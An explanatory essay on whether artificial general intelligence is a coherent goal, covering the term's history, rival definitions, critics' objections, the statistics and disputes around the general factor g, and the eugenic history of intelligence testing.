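# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent goal? The doubts of AI ethics critics and the replies of safety researchers

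## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and what do its critics doubt?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical or claimed AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Narrow AI, by contrast, works in a single domain, such as chess. Several large AI companies say they aim to build AGI. Some scholars who study AI's effects on society object to this goal, for different reasons. One objection is that the term has no definite meaning, and another is that AGI is not worth building, whatever the term means.

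### Where the phrase came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Most of the paper concerns arms races between states that can manufacture weapons molecule by molecule. It discusses AI late, as a second technology that could automate arms production. Gubrud had in mind systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and reason with general knowledge. They did not have to be conscious or built like a brain, as long as they could replace people at almost any point in industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle.

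Today's usage comes from a book title instead. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful AI with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. He gives 2005 as the book's date, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates the term's spread to 2007.

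The existing alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Goertzel disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd label for a program that plays chess as well as Deep Blue did, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He admitted that "artificial general intelligence" had faults too, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea what intelligence is. But he liked its association with the general factor, or g, the single statistical dimension that summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Several critics now object to the phrase because of this association.

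### Five definitions and one imagined system

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a less demanding definition, common in expert surveys, called "high-level machine intelligence". It requires only that a system carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

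Goertzel's own definition, broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, doesn't specify how broad those capabilities must be. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence without reference to humans. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) summarizes their definition as an agent's capacity to achieve goals across diverse environments, which they also expressed as a formula. They call this "universal intelligence" because they find human intelligence "far too limited" a standard, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) reports.

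Researchers at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that grew out of Legg's company, replaced the yes-or-no question with a grid of performance and generality in their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*. The version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, better than every human. Level 4 requires performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are listed at Level 4 as narrow systems, but no general system is listed at that level. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the laboratory added a list of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

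In the fifth definition, from *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this standard into ten equally weighted abilities, drawn from the psychology of mental testing, and count only a score of 100% as AGI. They deliberately leave out physical skill and economic value.

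Imagine a system that runs on office computers. It writes contracts, keeps accounts, programs and answers customers better than the people who do these jobs now, and it works for days without supervision. Suppose that such jobs make up most of the work people pay for. But the system has no body, forgets by the next day what a colleague teaches it, and does badly in surroundings unlike any in its training.

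| Definition | Measure | Does the office system count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, at most economically valuable work | Yes |
| Goertzel | Broad abilities at the human level and beyond | Arguable |
| Legg and Hutter | Reaching goals across diverse environments | There is no pass mark; weak where the setting is new |
| "Levels of AGI" | Percentiles of skilled adults, by breadth | It gets a grade, and its lack of a body does not lower it |
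| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, on ten abilities | No: it cannot store new memories, so it cannot reach 100% |

The answer in Goertzel's row could easily be "no". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that he has also taken up a test that the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, in which a machine must walk into an average American home and make coffee.

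A machine could also meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but fail OpenAI's, so neither definition is simply a stricter version of the other. A machine with the memory, reasoning and general knowledge of a good secondary-school teacher, and no special talent, would meet the first definition. It would fail the second because it would outperform hardly anyone at their own job.

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He did not apply the charter's definition. Five months earlier,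 heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) had reported that the company's new statement of principles put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

Musser collected other verdicts that month in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with the first large language models, which were clumsy but could attempt almost anything. He separates how good a system is from how general it is. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds it fast but without a creative spark. Little of this dispute is about what the model can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds the same pattern in 2023, when a research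 team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early language model. People largely agreed on what the model had done but kept arguing over whether it counted as AGI.

### The critics and the safety researchers

"AI ethics critics" is a loose label for scholars who study AI's present harms and the power relations around it, and who doubt the AGI project. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Alex Hanna is a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote a much-discussed paper on the ideologies behind AGI. Stephen Cave, at the University of Cambridge, studies the history of the idea of intelligence. Borhane Blili-Hamelin belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, and one of his two co-authors on *Unsocial Intelligence* works at Google Research, so not all the critics work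 outside the industry. They also disagree with one another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that skeptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

Safety researchers work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and founder of the non-profit LawZero, both helped write the well-educated-adult definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for decades that a machine much smarter than people could escape their control. Many more safety researchers work at AI companies. Some safety researchers share the critics' complaint that the term is vague. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "frustratingly nebulous" and try to define it more precisely. Others prefer to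 avoid the term and describe dangerous abilities one at a time.

### Five doubts

Critics say that AGI has no agreed definition, that no test measures it, that its root concept comes from eugenics, that companies use it as a marketing term, and that it would be a bad goal even if everyone agreed on what it was. These objections often appear in a single paragraph, as though each supported the rest, but they need separate answers.

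The most familiar complaint is that AGI lacks a clear definition. Hanna and Bender (2025) press this point in *The Myth of AGI*, citing Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more exact objection to the phrase "human-level intelligence". Humans differ greatly, and there is no agreement on which tasks count, how to add up the abilities, or how much time and equipment humans and machines may each use. This is a good objection to one-line definitions. It has less force against Hendrycks and colleagues, who specify a list and its weights, although nobody else has to accept their list.

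Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that agreement on what AGI means is so hard to reach because intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. A doctor who calls a patient healthy, for example, reports on the state of a body and also approves of it. Two doctors can accept every test result and still disagree about whether a deaf athlete is in perfect health. Similarly, a definition of AGI implies a view about which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter favours paid work over unpaid work, and "Levels of AGI" favours mental abilities over physical ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard this as a legitimate disagreement about values that people ought to have openly, and do not conclude from it that the term is empty.

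Bender comes much closer to that conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that even plain "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The label covers programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, translate, and match photographs of faces, which she writes are separate systems built for separate purposes. She is right about those products, but her description fits the models of late 2026 less well. Fried reports that OpenAI says Astra alone can lay out a circuit board, build a three-dimensional city scene, and draft a tax return.

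Whether such a performance shows *general intelligence* is a question about measurement, and psychologists have useful terms for it. A construct is a property that people can't observe directly and must infer from measurements. For example, a psychologist infers anxiety from a patient's answers, sleep and pulse. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is said to measure. An arithmetic exam full of long English word problems has poor validity for a child who is still learning English, because a low mark may reflect her reading rather than her arithmetic.

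Bender makes a similar criticism of benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Researchers have treated the size of an image collection, or the variety of tasks in a language test, as a stand-in for generality. She argues that a high score on a finite set of questions does not establish an ability such as reasoning without a theory of how the system arrives at its answers.

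A precise definition does not guarantee a valid measure. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. That criterion is definite and easy to check, but hardly anyone would call it a valid measure of intelligence. Measurement can also be useful before a satisfactory definition exists, as thermometers were long before physicists had one for temperature.

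The third doubt is about the concept's history. Gebru and Torres trace a line from eugenics, the movement to "improve" human populations by controlling who has children, to the people who set out to build AGI. Supporters of eugenics took a close interest in intelligence tests. Cave writes about the older use of intelligence to rank people and justify the rule of some over others. Bender describes intelligence in humans as an ill-defined concept "based on race science". Goertzel's remark about g shows that critics did not invent the link between the name and mental testing. Such a history would not by itself make the term vague or a test invalid, but it gives people a reason to check which assumptions the concept has inherited.

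Hanna and Bender mainly criticise the commercial use of the term. They call AGI a "vague signifier" that attracts private capital and public spending while helping executives avoid accountability. Siegler, a technology columnist rather than an ethics critic, also calls it a marketing term, and sees no downside for OpenAI in using it as one. The vagueness helps companies because they can claim to have achieved AGI and nobody can disprove it. But a marketing term can still have an exact meaning, as with "horsepower", which James Watt popularised to sell steam engines and engineers kept as a unit.

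The remaining doubt, about the goal, is shared by the most varied group of people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI companies pass off a political question, which machines are worth building, as a technical one. Gebru and Torres would prefer systems with a narrow, stated purpose, because engineers can test those. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* argues that imitating humans is too modest an ambition for AI. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* questions the value of general intelligence itself, because the longest-surviving lineages on Earth have done without it. Yudkowsky doesn't want companies to build AGI soon because he thinks it is all too possible.

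This last doubt is in tension with the claim that AGI means nothing. If the term has no meaning, it is hard to see how a finished AGI could be dangerous or otherwise undesirable. Critics who hold both views can reply that companies cause harm by pursuing AGI, even if no such thing can exist. Bender's examples of such harm are the exploitation of workers who label data and software that supposedly detects criminality in a face.

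## Is general intelligence a real property of people?

Several critics argue that AGI copies a construct that was already doubtful in humans. Goertzel liked that the name "AGI" evoked g, the general factor of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list the main complaints about g: the statistics behind it cannot identify a cause, psychologists check intelligence tests against other intelligence tests, and the tests are unfair to disabled people and some racial groups. Psychologists and statisticians have argued about the first complaint for more than a century, and they have settled more of it than either side usually admits.

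### Spearman's general factor

Nobody disputes that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look as different as defining words and continuing a pattern of shapes. The British psychologist Charles Spearman found this in schoolchildren's marks and published it in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He explained a child's mark in English, for example, as the sum of a general ability used in every subject (known as g), an ability used only in English, and luck.

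Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work, explains many correlations by a few unobserved variables, called factors. A correlation of 0 means one score doesn't help predict another, and a correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion. The correlation between a test and a factor is the test's "loading". In a textbook chapter, *Factor Models* (2016), the statistician Cosma Shalizi shows that if a single factor explains the correlations, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

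Suppose a psychologist gives many people four tests (vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern puzzles and digit recall) and every pair of tests correlates at 0.49. One factor with a loading of 0.7 on each test fits these results exactly, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for all six pairs. The factor accounts for 49% of the variation in each test's scores, since that share is the square of the loading. The other 51% is particular to the test or due to chance.

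When all the correlations are equal, a single factor fits them easily, so the fit is not impressive. Spearman used a stricter check. If four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single shared factor, the first two correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42, and the product of those correlations is 0.3024. Pairing the first test with the fourth and the second with the third gives correlations of 0.54 and 0.56, and their product is also 0.3024. Any four tests that share only one factor must pass this "tetrad" check, and an arbitrary set of correlations would usually fail it. The school marks Spearman studied passed approximately, as long as he left out music.

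Spearman concluded from the pattern in test scores that a general factor, g, must exist. Shalizi calls this a fallacy because something other than a single cause might also produce the pattern. The pattern broke down once psychologists tried larger and more varied sets of tests. They responded by adding further factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and kept g as the largest. Psychologists today therefore defend a more modest version of g than Spearman's.

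### The same correlations without a general cause

By 1914, Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, had seen another possible explanation for the pattern. The mind might contain, for example, a thousand small elements, such as scraps of knowledge and habits of thought, that are independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Each test would draw on a random 49% of them, and a person's score would be the sum of those 490 elements.

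Any two tests will then share about 240 elements, because 49% of 490 is 240. If all the elements vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the tests is the shared fraction, 240/490, or 0.49. Every pair of tests has this expected correlation, as in the one-factor example. Yet the model contains no general cause, and only about 58 of the thousand elements (1,000 × 0.49⁴) enter all four tests.

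Thomson had no computer, so he tested the idea with a deck of cards and 5,220 rolls of dice. Shalizi repeated the exercise on a computer for his 2007 essay *g, a Statistical Myth*. He simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities taking 11 tests, the number in an earlier edition of a widely used adult intelligence test. Only three of the abilities contributed to every test. Factor analysis still produced a single factor that accounted for nearly half of the variation in scores, and a standard statistical check did not indicate that a second factor was needed.

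Algebraically, a general factor appears whenever all the correlations between tests are positive. Defenders of g, the general factor in intelligence tests, often point out how much of the variation in scores it accounts for. Shalizi tested that argument with correlations picked at random, requiring only that they be positive. With five tests, one factor accounted for 47% of the variation on average, while g typically accounts for about a third on real intelligence tests.

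Algebra doesn't require scores on different mental tests to correlate positively. People who are good with words could have tended to be worse with numbers, but they tend to be better. When personality questionnaires are analyzed the same way as mental tests, they usually yield about five separate dimensions. The positive correlation between mental tests is therefore a discovery about people, and g is a compact way to describe it.

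Thomson's model also has problems. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two defenders of g, pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although under the model a narrow test should draw on few elements. They also noted that some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one skill and spares the rest, whereas damage to randomly scattered elements should lower many scores a little. These are good objections to purely random sampling. Shalizi adds, against his own side, that the model imitates a single factor too well, since real test batteries fail the check that his simulated one passed.

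Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman differently. Thomson assumed that every element can raise the score on any test. Tredoux argues that each element is therefore already a small piece of general ability, and that Thomson divided g rather than eliminating it. Tredoux has a point, because test scores alone cannot separate Spearman's account from Thomson's. *Measuring mental capacity*, a 2013 comparison, describes the two as statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of how the brain works.

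An experiment that tried to change people's scores could distinguish the two explanations, which more correlations between tests will never do. If g were one physical property, such as the speed of nerve signals, a drug that improved it should raise scores on every test. If Thomson was right, changing one element would raise scores on only some tests.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) suggest a third explanation in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, which is that abilities correlate because each helps the others to develop. A child with a good short-term memory learns strategies more easily, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They call this mutualism, a term from ecology, and compare the mind to a lake. If clean water, plants and fish support one another, a factor analysis of many lakes might well produce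 a general factor of lake quality, even with no single substance behind it.

They adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the level of one mental process, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. The sum covers all the other processes, and Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i. Growth stops when

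xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each process ends up above its own limit by the amount of help it gets.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew the limit of each process independently, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for language. When the processes didn't help one another, the scores did not correlate. When each process helped every other with a strength (Mᵢⱼ) of 0.05, the scores correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well.

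The second equation shows why. Solving it for all sixteen processes together gives each one a level proportional to its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all sixteen limits. Every process in one person shares the same sum, but the sum differs between people, so it raises or lowers all of a person's scores together. The sum is not a single cause, since one person's may be high because of memory and another's because of language.

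Mutualism also fits a finding that theories of g rarely address: test results from the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, while results from late childhood predict them well. In the simulations, the processes start out uncorrelated and become correlated as they grow. The psychologists also got a more realistic structure, with several group factors under a general one, by making processes help each other more within related groups than between them. These results show that mutualism could produce the pattern. Testing whether it does so in actual children requires studies that follow them over years.

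### Is g a thing?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused intelligence testers of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a physical object. He argued that they mistook a line through a set of data points for a thing in the brain that people have more or less of. His technical argument was that g depends on where the analyst places the lines through the data.

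An example makes this easier to see. Take two verbal tests and two spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.5 and tests of different kinds at 0.3. Two quite different pairs of factors fit these numbers equally well:

| Tests | Loading on a general factor | Loading on a "words versus shapes" factor | Loading on a verbal factor | Loading on a spatial factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
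| The two verbal tests | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| The two spatial tests | 0.63 | −0.32 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

With two factors, one calculates the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results. For the two verbal tests, the first pair of factors gives 0.63 × 0.63 + 0.32 × 0.32 and the second gives 0.67 × 0.67 + 0.22 × 0.22, both about 0.5. For a verbal and a spatial test, both pairs give about 0.3. Only the first pair includes a general factor, but because the two pairs give the same correlations, no amount of test data can show which is correct.

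Gould took this to mean that g has no inherent reality. But in a third description, the verbal factor affects only verbal tests, the spatial factor affects only spatial tests, and the two factors correlate at 0.6. That correlation then needs an explanation, so g returns as a higher-level factor. Redrawing the lines changes where the general factor appears, but it doesn't remove the positive correlations that gave rise to it.

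John Carroll, a psychologist who spent much of his career on factor analysis, replied to Gould in a retrospective review. Carroll (1995) argued that factors are dimensions, comparable to abstractions such as mass or gravity, and that using a noun for one doesn't turn it into an object. He called the claim that a factor is a cause "only a hypothesis", which other evidence must confirm or refute. His account fairly describes careful practice, and he acknowledged that factor analysts who regard factors as things are wrong.

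The philosopher Clark Glymour thought that Gould had reached the right verdict on g partly for the wrong reasons. Physical theories also have rivals that fit the same observations, and scientists first proposed atoms as unseen things that would explain what they saw, so rejecting g on these grounds would mean rejecting most of science as well. In *What Went Wrong?*, Glymour (1998) made the narrower complaint that nobody had proved that factor analysis finds the true causes, even with unlimited, perfect data. Spearman's followers had also assumed one common cause at the start and added others only to explain the remaining correlation. If a single cause could explain most of the correlation, they would attribute it to one, whether or not that was true. This seems the most damaging criticism of the causal reading of g, because it applies to this particular method and not to unseen causes in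 general.

### The hierarchy of abilities

Many psychologists now classify mental abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow skills, such as picturing how a shape would look from behind. The middle level contains around ten broad abilities, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing and speed. The top level is the general factor, g.

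Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which they build up through learning. Besides correlations, the evidence for this distinction includes how the two change with age. Fluid ability peaks in early adulthood, while crystallized ability tends to go on improving, and a single quantity could hardly do both. John Horn, Cattell's student, added more broad abilities and saw no need for g. Carroll's 1993 reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results put g at the top. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model combines the three men's work, although Horn and Carroll disagreed about whether g exists.

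This matters for AGI because Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their definition from the broad level of the CHC model. Their total is the sum of ten separate scores, so it would mean the same thing even if g did not exist. A critic of their definition therefore has to show that they chose the wrong abilities or weights, rather than only criticize g.

### What the tests measure

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He offered this as a narrow definition to start from, until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He regretted that they hadn't picked a more technical word, and warned that skill and knowledge were equally important parts of mental life. People have quoted the sentence ever since as an admission that intelligence testing is circular, though Boring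 meant it more modestly.

Even so, the reasoning is circular, because psychologists accept a new intelligence test if it correlates well with the old ones, and then cite the high correlations among intelligence tests as evidence for g. One of Shalizi's examples with random data shows how selecting tests this way inflates the result. A single factor accounted for 56% of the variation across five made-up tests. When he dropped the test that fitted worst, as a test designer might, the figure rose to 68%, although the data were still meaningless.

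One way to avoid this circularity is to give the tests to people they weren't designed for. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, gathered 97 sets of test results covering more than 52,000 people. A single factor emerged directly in 71 of the sets, and in 23 others it emerged at a higher level, above several group factors. This makes it hard to call g a peculiarity of Western schooling. But the result doesn't help identify the cause of the correlations, because Thomson's elements and mutualism would also predict positive correlations everywhere.

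Another response is to test whether g predicts something other than scores on intelligence tests. Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and Educational Achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and a general factor in their national examination results at 16. That is a very strong correlation for psychology. Some of the correlation is by design, because Alfred Binet created the first practical intelligence test to identify children who would struggle at school.

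Job performance is a more independent test. For two decades, the standard figure for its correlation with general mental ability was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.31.

The dispute is about how far to adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance. Employers can measure the performance only of people they hired. If they hired the high scorers, the low scorers are missing from the data and the correlation looks too small, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that the usual adjustment was much too large, because most of the studies had tested people already in their jobs, who had not been selected by that test. Their revision reduces the share of the differences in performance that the tests account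 for, which is the square of the correlation, from 26% to about 10%. Some personnel psychologists think the revision goes too far. Even at 0.31, a test is useful to a firm that hires thousands of people, but it is a poor basis for judging any one of them.

A score doesn't have to reflect a single cause to predict well, either. Shalizi suggests adding physical fitness and good looks to IQ. The combined score would probably predict success in life better than IQ does, but nobody would think it measured one thing.

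Whether the tests are unfair is harder to settle. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research on teachers' expectations and on the fear of confirming a stereotype, both of which may affect some groups' scores more than others'. Disability advocates object that standard tests ignore how a person manages in everyday social settings. Defenders often answer that a given score predicts later results in the same way for different groups. Shalizi, drawing on work by the psychometrician Roger Millsap, replies that this is weak evidence of fairness and may even be evidence of unfairness. If two groups differed in the underlying trait, and an imperfect test measured it equally well in both, the same score should generally predict different results for each group.

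Average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. A score therefore depends partly on when and where a person grew up. Eugenicists ignored the possibility of such influences when they used test scores to rank populations.

This evidence supports g as a summary of test scores but does not prove that g causes them. Van der Maas and colleagues draw the same distinction and regard the summary as well established. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that treating g as mere shorthand may avoid the objections about causes and circularity. Thomson himself conceded in 1950 that a factor might be no more real than "an index of the cost of living" and still influence people's lives. Governments, for example, use such an index to set pensions. Bender's description of human intelligence as ill-defined is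 fair to the everyday word, for which two dozen experts once gave two dozen definitions (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024, *Defining intelligence*), but less fair to g, which has an exact definition for any given set of tests and people.

### From people to machines

Both sides of the AGI debate tend to overlook that g describes differences between people. To find it, a psychologist has to give many people the same tests and compare their scores. In a town of identical clones with the same upbringing and the same scores, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g, even though each clone could still read, count and plan a holiday.

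Critics who refute g as a single cause have not shown that a machine cannot have broad abilities, since the clones have broad abilities and no g. Even if g is real, a machine that reasons well may not remember well. Human abilities go together because of something about humans, whether that is a shared biological cause, overlapping elements, or years of growing up in which one skill helps develop another, and this may not hold for a machine built another way.

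Shalizi analysed ten measurements of different car models and found that the leading factor was roughly size, with longer cars also tending to be heavier, more powerful and more expensive. This generalisation is sound for cars but would mislead anyone who applied it to a racing motorcycle. The imagined office system, which is an expert at contracts but cannot store new memories, is a similar case. A human lawyer with that profile would have a rare form of amnesia, but the combination is perfectly possible in a machine.

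Gignac and Szodorai apply the human idea to machines more carefully. They describe AGI as reflecting the variance that AI systems' performances share, just as g reflects the variance that people's scores share. Researchers can look for such a factor by testing many AI models, and any factor they find will need its own explanation. But AGI in this sense is a property of a population of systems, and an engineer cannot build a correlation across systems into one machine. A company that sets out to build a single broadly capable system has a different goal, and has to specify which abilities it means.

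## How is AGI linked to eugenics, and does the link count against it?

A company that has to specify which abilities it means by AGI can borrow a list from the psychology of intelligence, as several AI researchers have. Many of the psychologists who established intelligence testing in the United States were active eugenicists. Hanna, Bender, Gebru, Torres and Cave all think this history bears on AGI, but they draw different conclusions from it, some much better supported than others.

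### Intelligence as a reason to rule

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that people have repeatedly used the concept of intelligence to justify some people's power over others. His earliest clear case is Aristotle, who held that some people are born to rule and others to obey, and that the rulers are the ones who possess reason. In his view, men have more reason than women, people who work with their minds have more than people who work with their bodies, and anyone without it "is a slave by nature". Plato had already proposed rule by philosophers, but as a plan for a new kind of state, while Aristotle was defending the order he lived in.

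For most of the next two thousand years the argument had little influence in Europe, because Christians valued piety above intelligence and kings claimed their thrones by birth or from God. Cave gives two political reasons for its return from the seventeenth century onwards. Republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with what Thomas Jefferson called a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talent. Colonial powers wanted to justify conquest and slavery, and did so by claiming that the peoples they conquered were less intelligent. By the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries nearly every European or North American who wrote about race assumed that white people were more intelligent, and the only real debate was whether culture or biology explained it. The biological explanation suited the colonisers better, because other peoples could eventually close a cultural gap.

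Anatomists then tried to measure mental ability by skull size, until their own results discredited the method in the mid-nineteenth century. The English scientist Francis Galton tried to study ability more directly. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he argued that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success in life, which implied that the poor were poor because they were less able. He wanted to discourage such people from having children, and in 1883 he coined the word "eugenics". "Intelligence" was not a common word in English before the late nineteenth century, and Cave thinks that eugenics helped to spread it.

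Cave concedes that other ideas, such as the contrast between civilised and savage peoples, served the same purpose. His short history can't show how much the idea of intelligence added to them.

### From a school test to sterilisation laws

Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to help French schools identify children who were so far behind that they needed special teaching, not to rank the rest of the class. His method gave each child a "mental age". A ten-year-old who could do only what a typical seven-year-old can do had a mental age of seven.

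Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, published a longer American version, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916. He adopted the intelligence quotient, or IQ, from the German psychologist William Stern. IQ was originally the child's mental age divided by the actual age and multiplied by 100, so the ten-year-old above would score 70. Terman regarded the score as a measure of inborn ability and was a leading member of a eugenics organisation. He called for new experiments on race and predicted that they would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

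During the First World War, a group of psychologists that included Carl Brigham of Princeton persuaded the US Army to test its recruits, and they tested about 1.75 million men. Brigham used the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to rank "Nordic" Europeans at the top and Black Americans at the bottom, with "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" Europeans in between, nearer the bottom. Gould later pointed out that immigrants in the army data scored higher the longer they had lived in the United States, which suggests that the tests partly measured familiarity with the country and its language. Brigham had instead concluded that the newer immigrants were of poorer stock.

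Brigham recanted in 1930, admitting that his analysis of inherited racial differences had no foundation. By then Congress had passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which sharply reduced immigration from southern and eastern Europe and later kept out many Jews trying to escape the Nazis. Cave writes that Brigham's work contributed to such laws, but historians disagree about how much. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein argued in 1983 that Congress had taken almost no notice of the tests. Herrnstein was hardly a neutral judge, since he later co-wrote *The Bell Curve*.

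Six American states had sterilisation laws by 1911, before Terman's test existed, and 24 had them by the end of the 1920s. The test gave officials a number they could put in a file. When the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the evidence against Carrie Buck, the young woman the state wanted to sterilise, included a mental age of nine on the Stanford-Binet. Germany modelled its 1933 sterilisation law on the American ones. California's sterilisation programme ran from 1909 to 1979.

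### A footnote in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about their experiments with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. To define intelligence, they cited an editorial in which, they wrote, 52 psychologists had tried to capture its essence in 1994. In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2023) looked up the editorial. Bender recalls hoping at first that the psychologists had written it to distance themselves from *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book by Herrnstein and Charles Murray that discussed racial differences in IQ, but they had written it to defend the book's science.

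The editorial is "Mainstream Science on Intelligence" (Gottfredson, 1994). Linda Gottfredson, a professor at the University of Delaware, had offered the *Wall Street Journal* an essay against critics of *The Bell Curve*. The editor preferred a short statement signed by ten to fifteen experts, so she drafted one with 25 numbered points. The first defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Bubeck and colleagues used this definition, which does not mention race.

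Many of the statement's later points are about racial differences in IQ. They put the average IQ of white Americans at about 100 and that of Black Americans at about 85, said there was no persuasive evidence that the gap was closing, and denied that the tests were biased against any group of native-born English speakers. The statement gave no definitive answer about the cause of the gap. It reported that most experts thought environment was important, and added that "genetics could be involved too". Its final point was that research on intelligence can't dictate any social policy, because it can't determine people's goals.

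Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign the statement, gave them less than a week and allowed no revisions. A hundred replied in time, of whom 52 signed and 48 declined. Seven of those who declined thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, and eleven did not know enough to say. Others seemed to agree with it but disliked the format or feared the consequences, such as losing their funding. She warns against drawing conclusions about who declined. Even so, about two fifths of those invited signed, which is weak support for calling the statement "mainstream".

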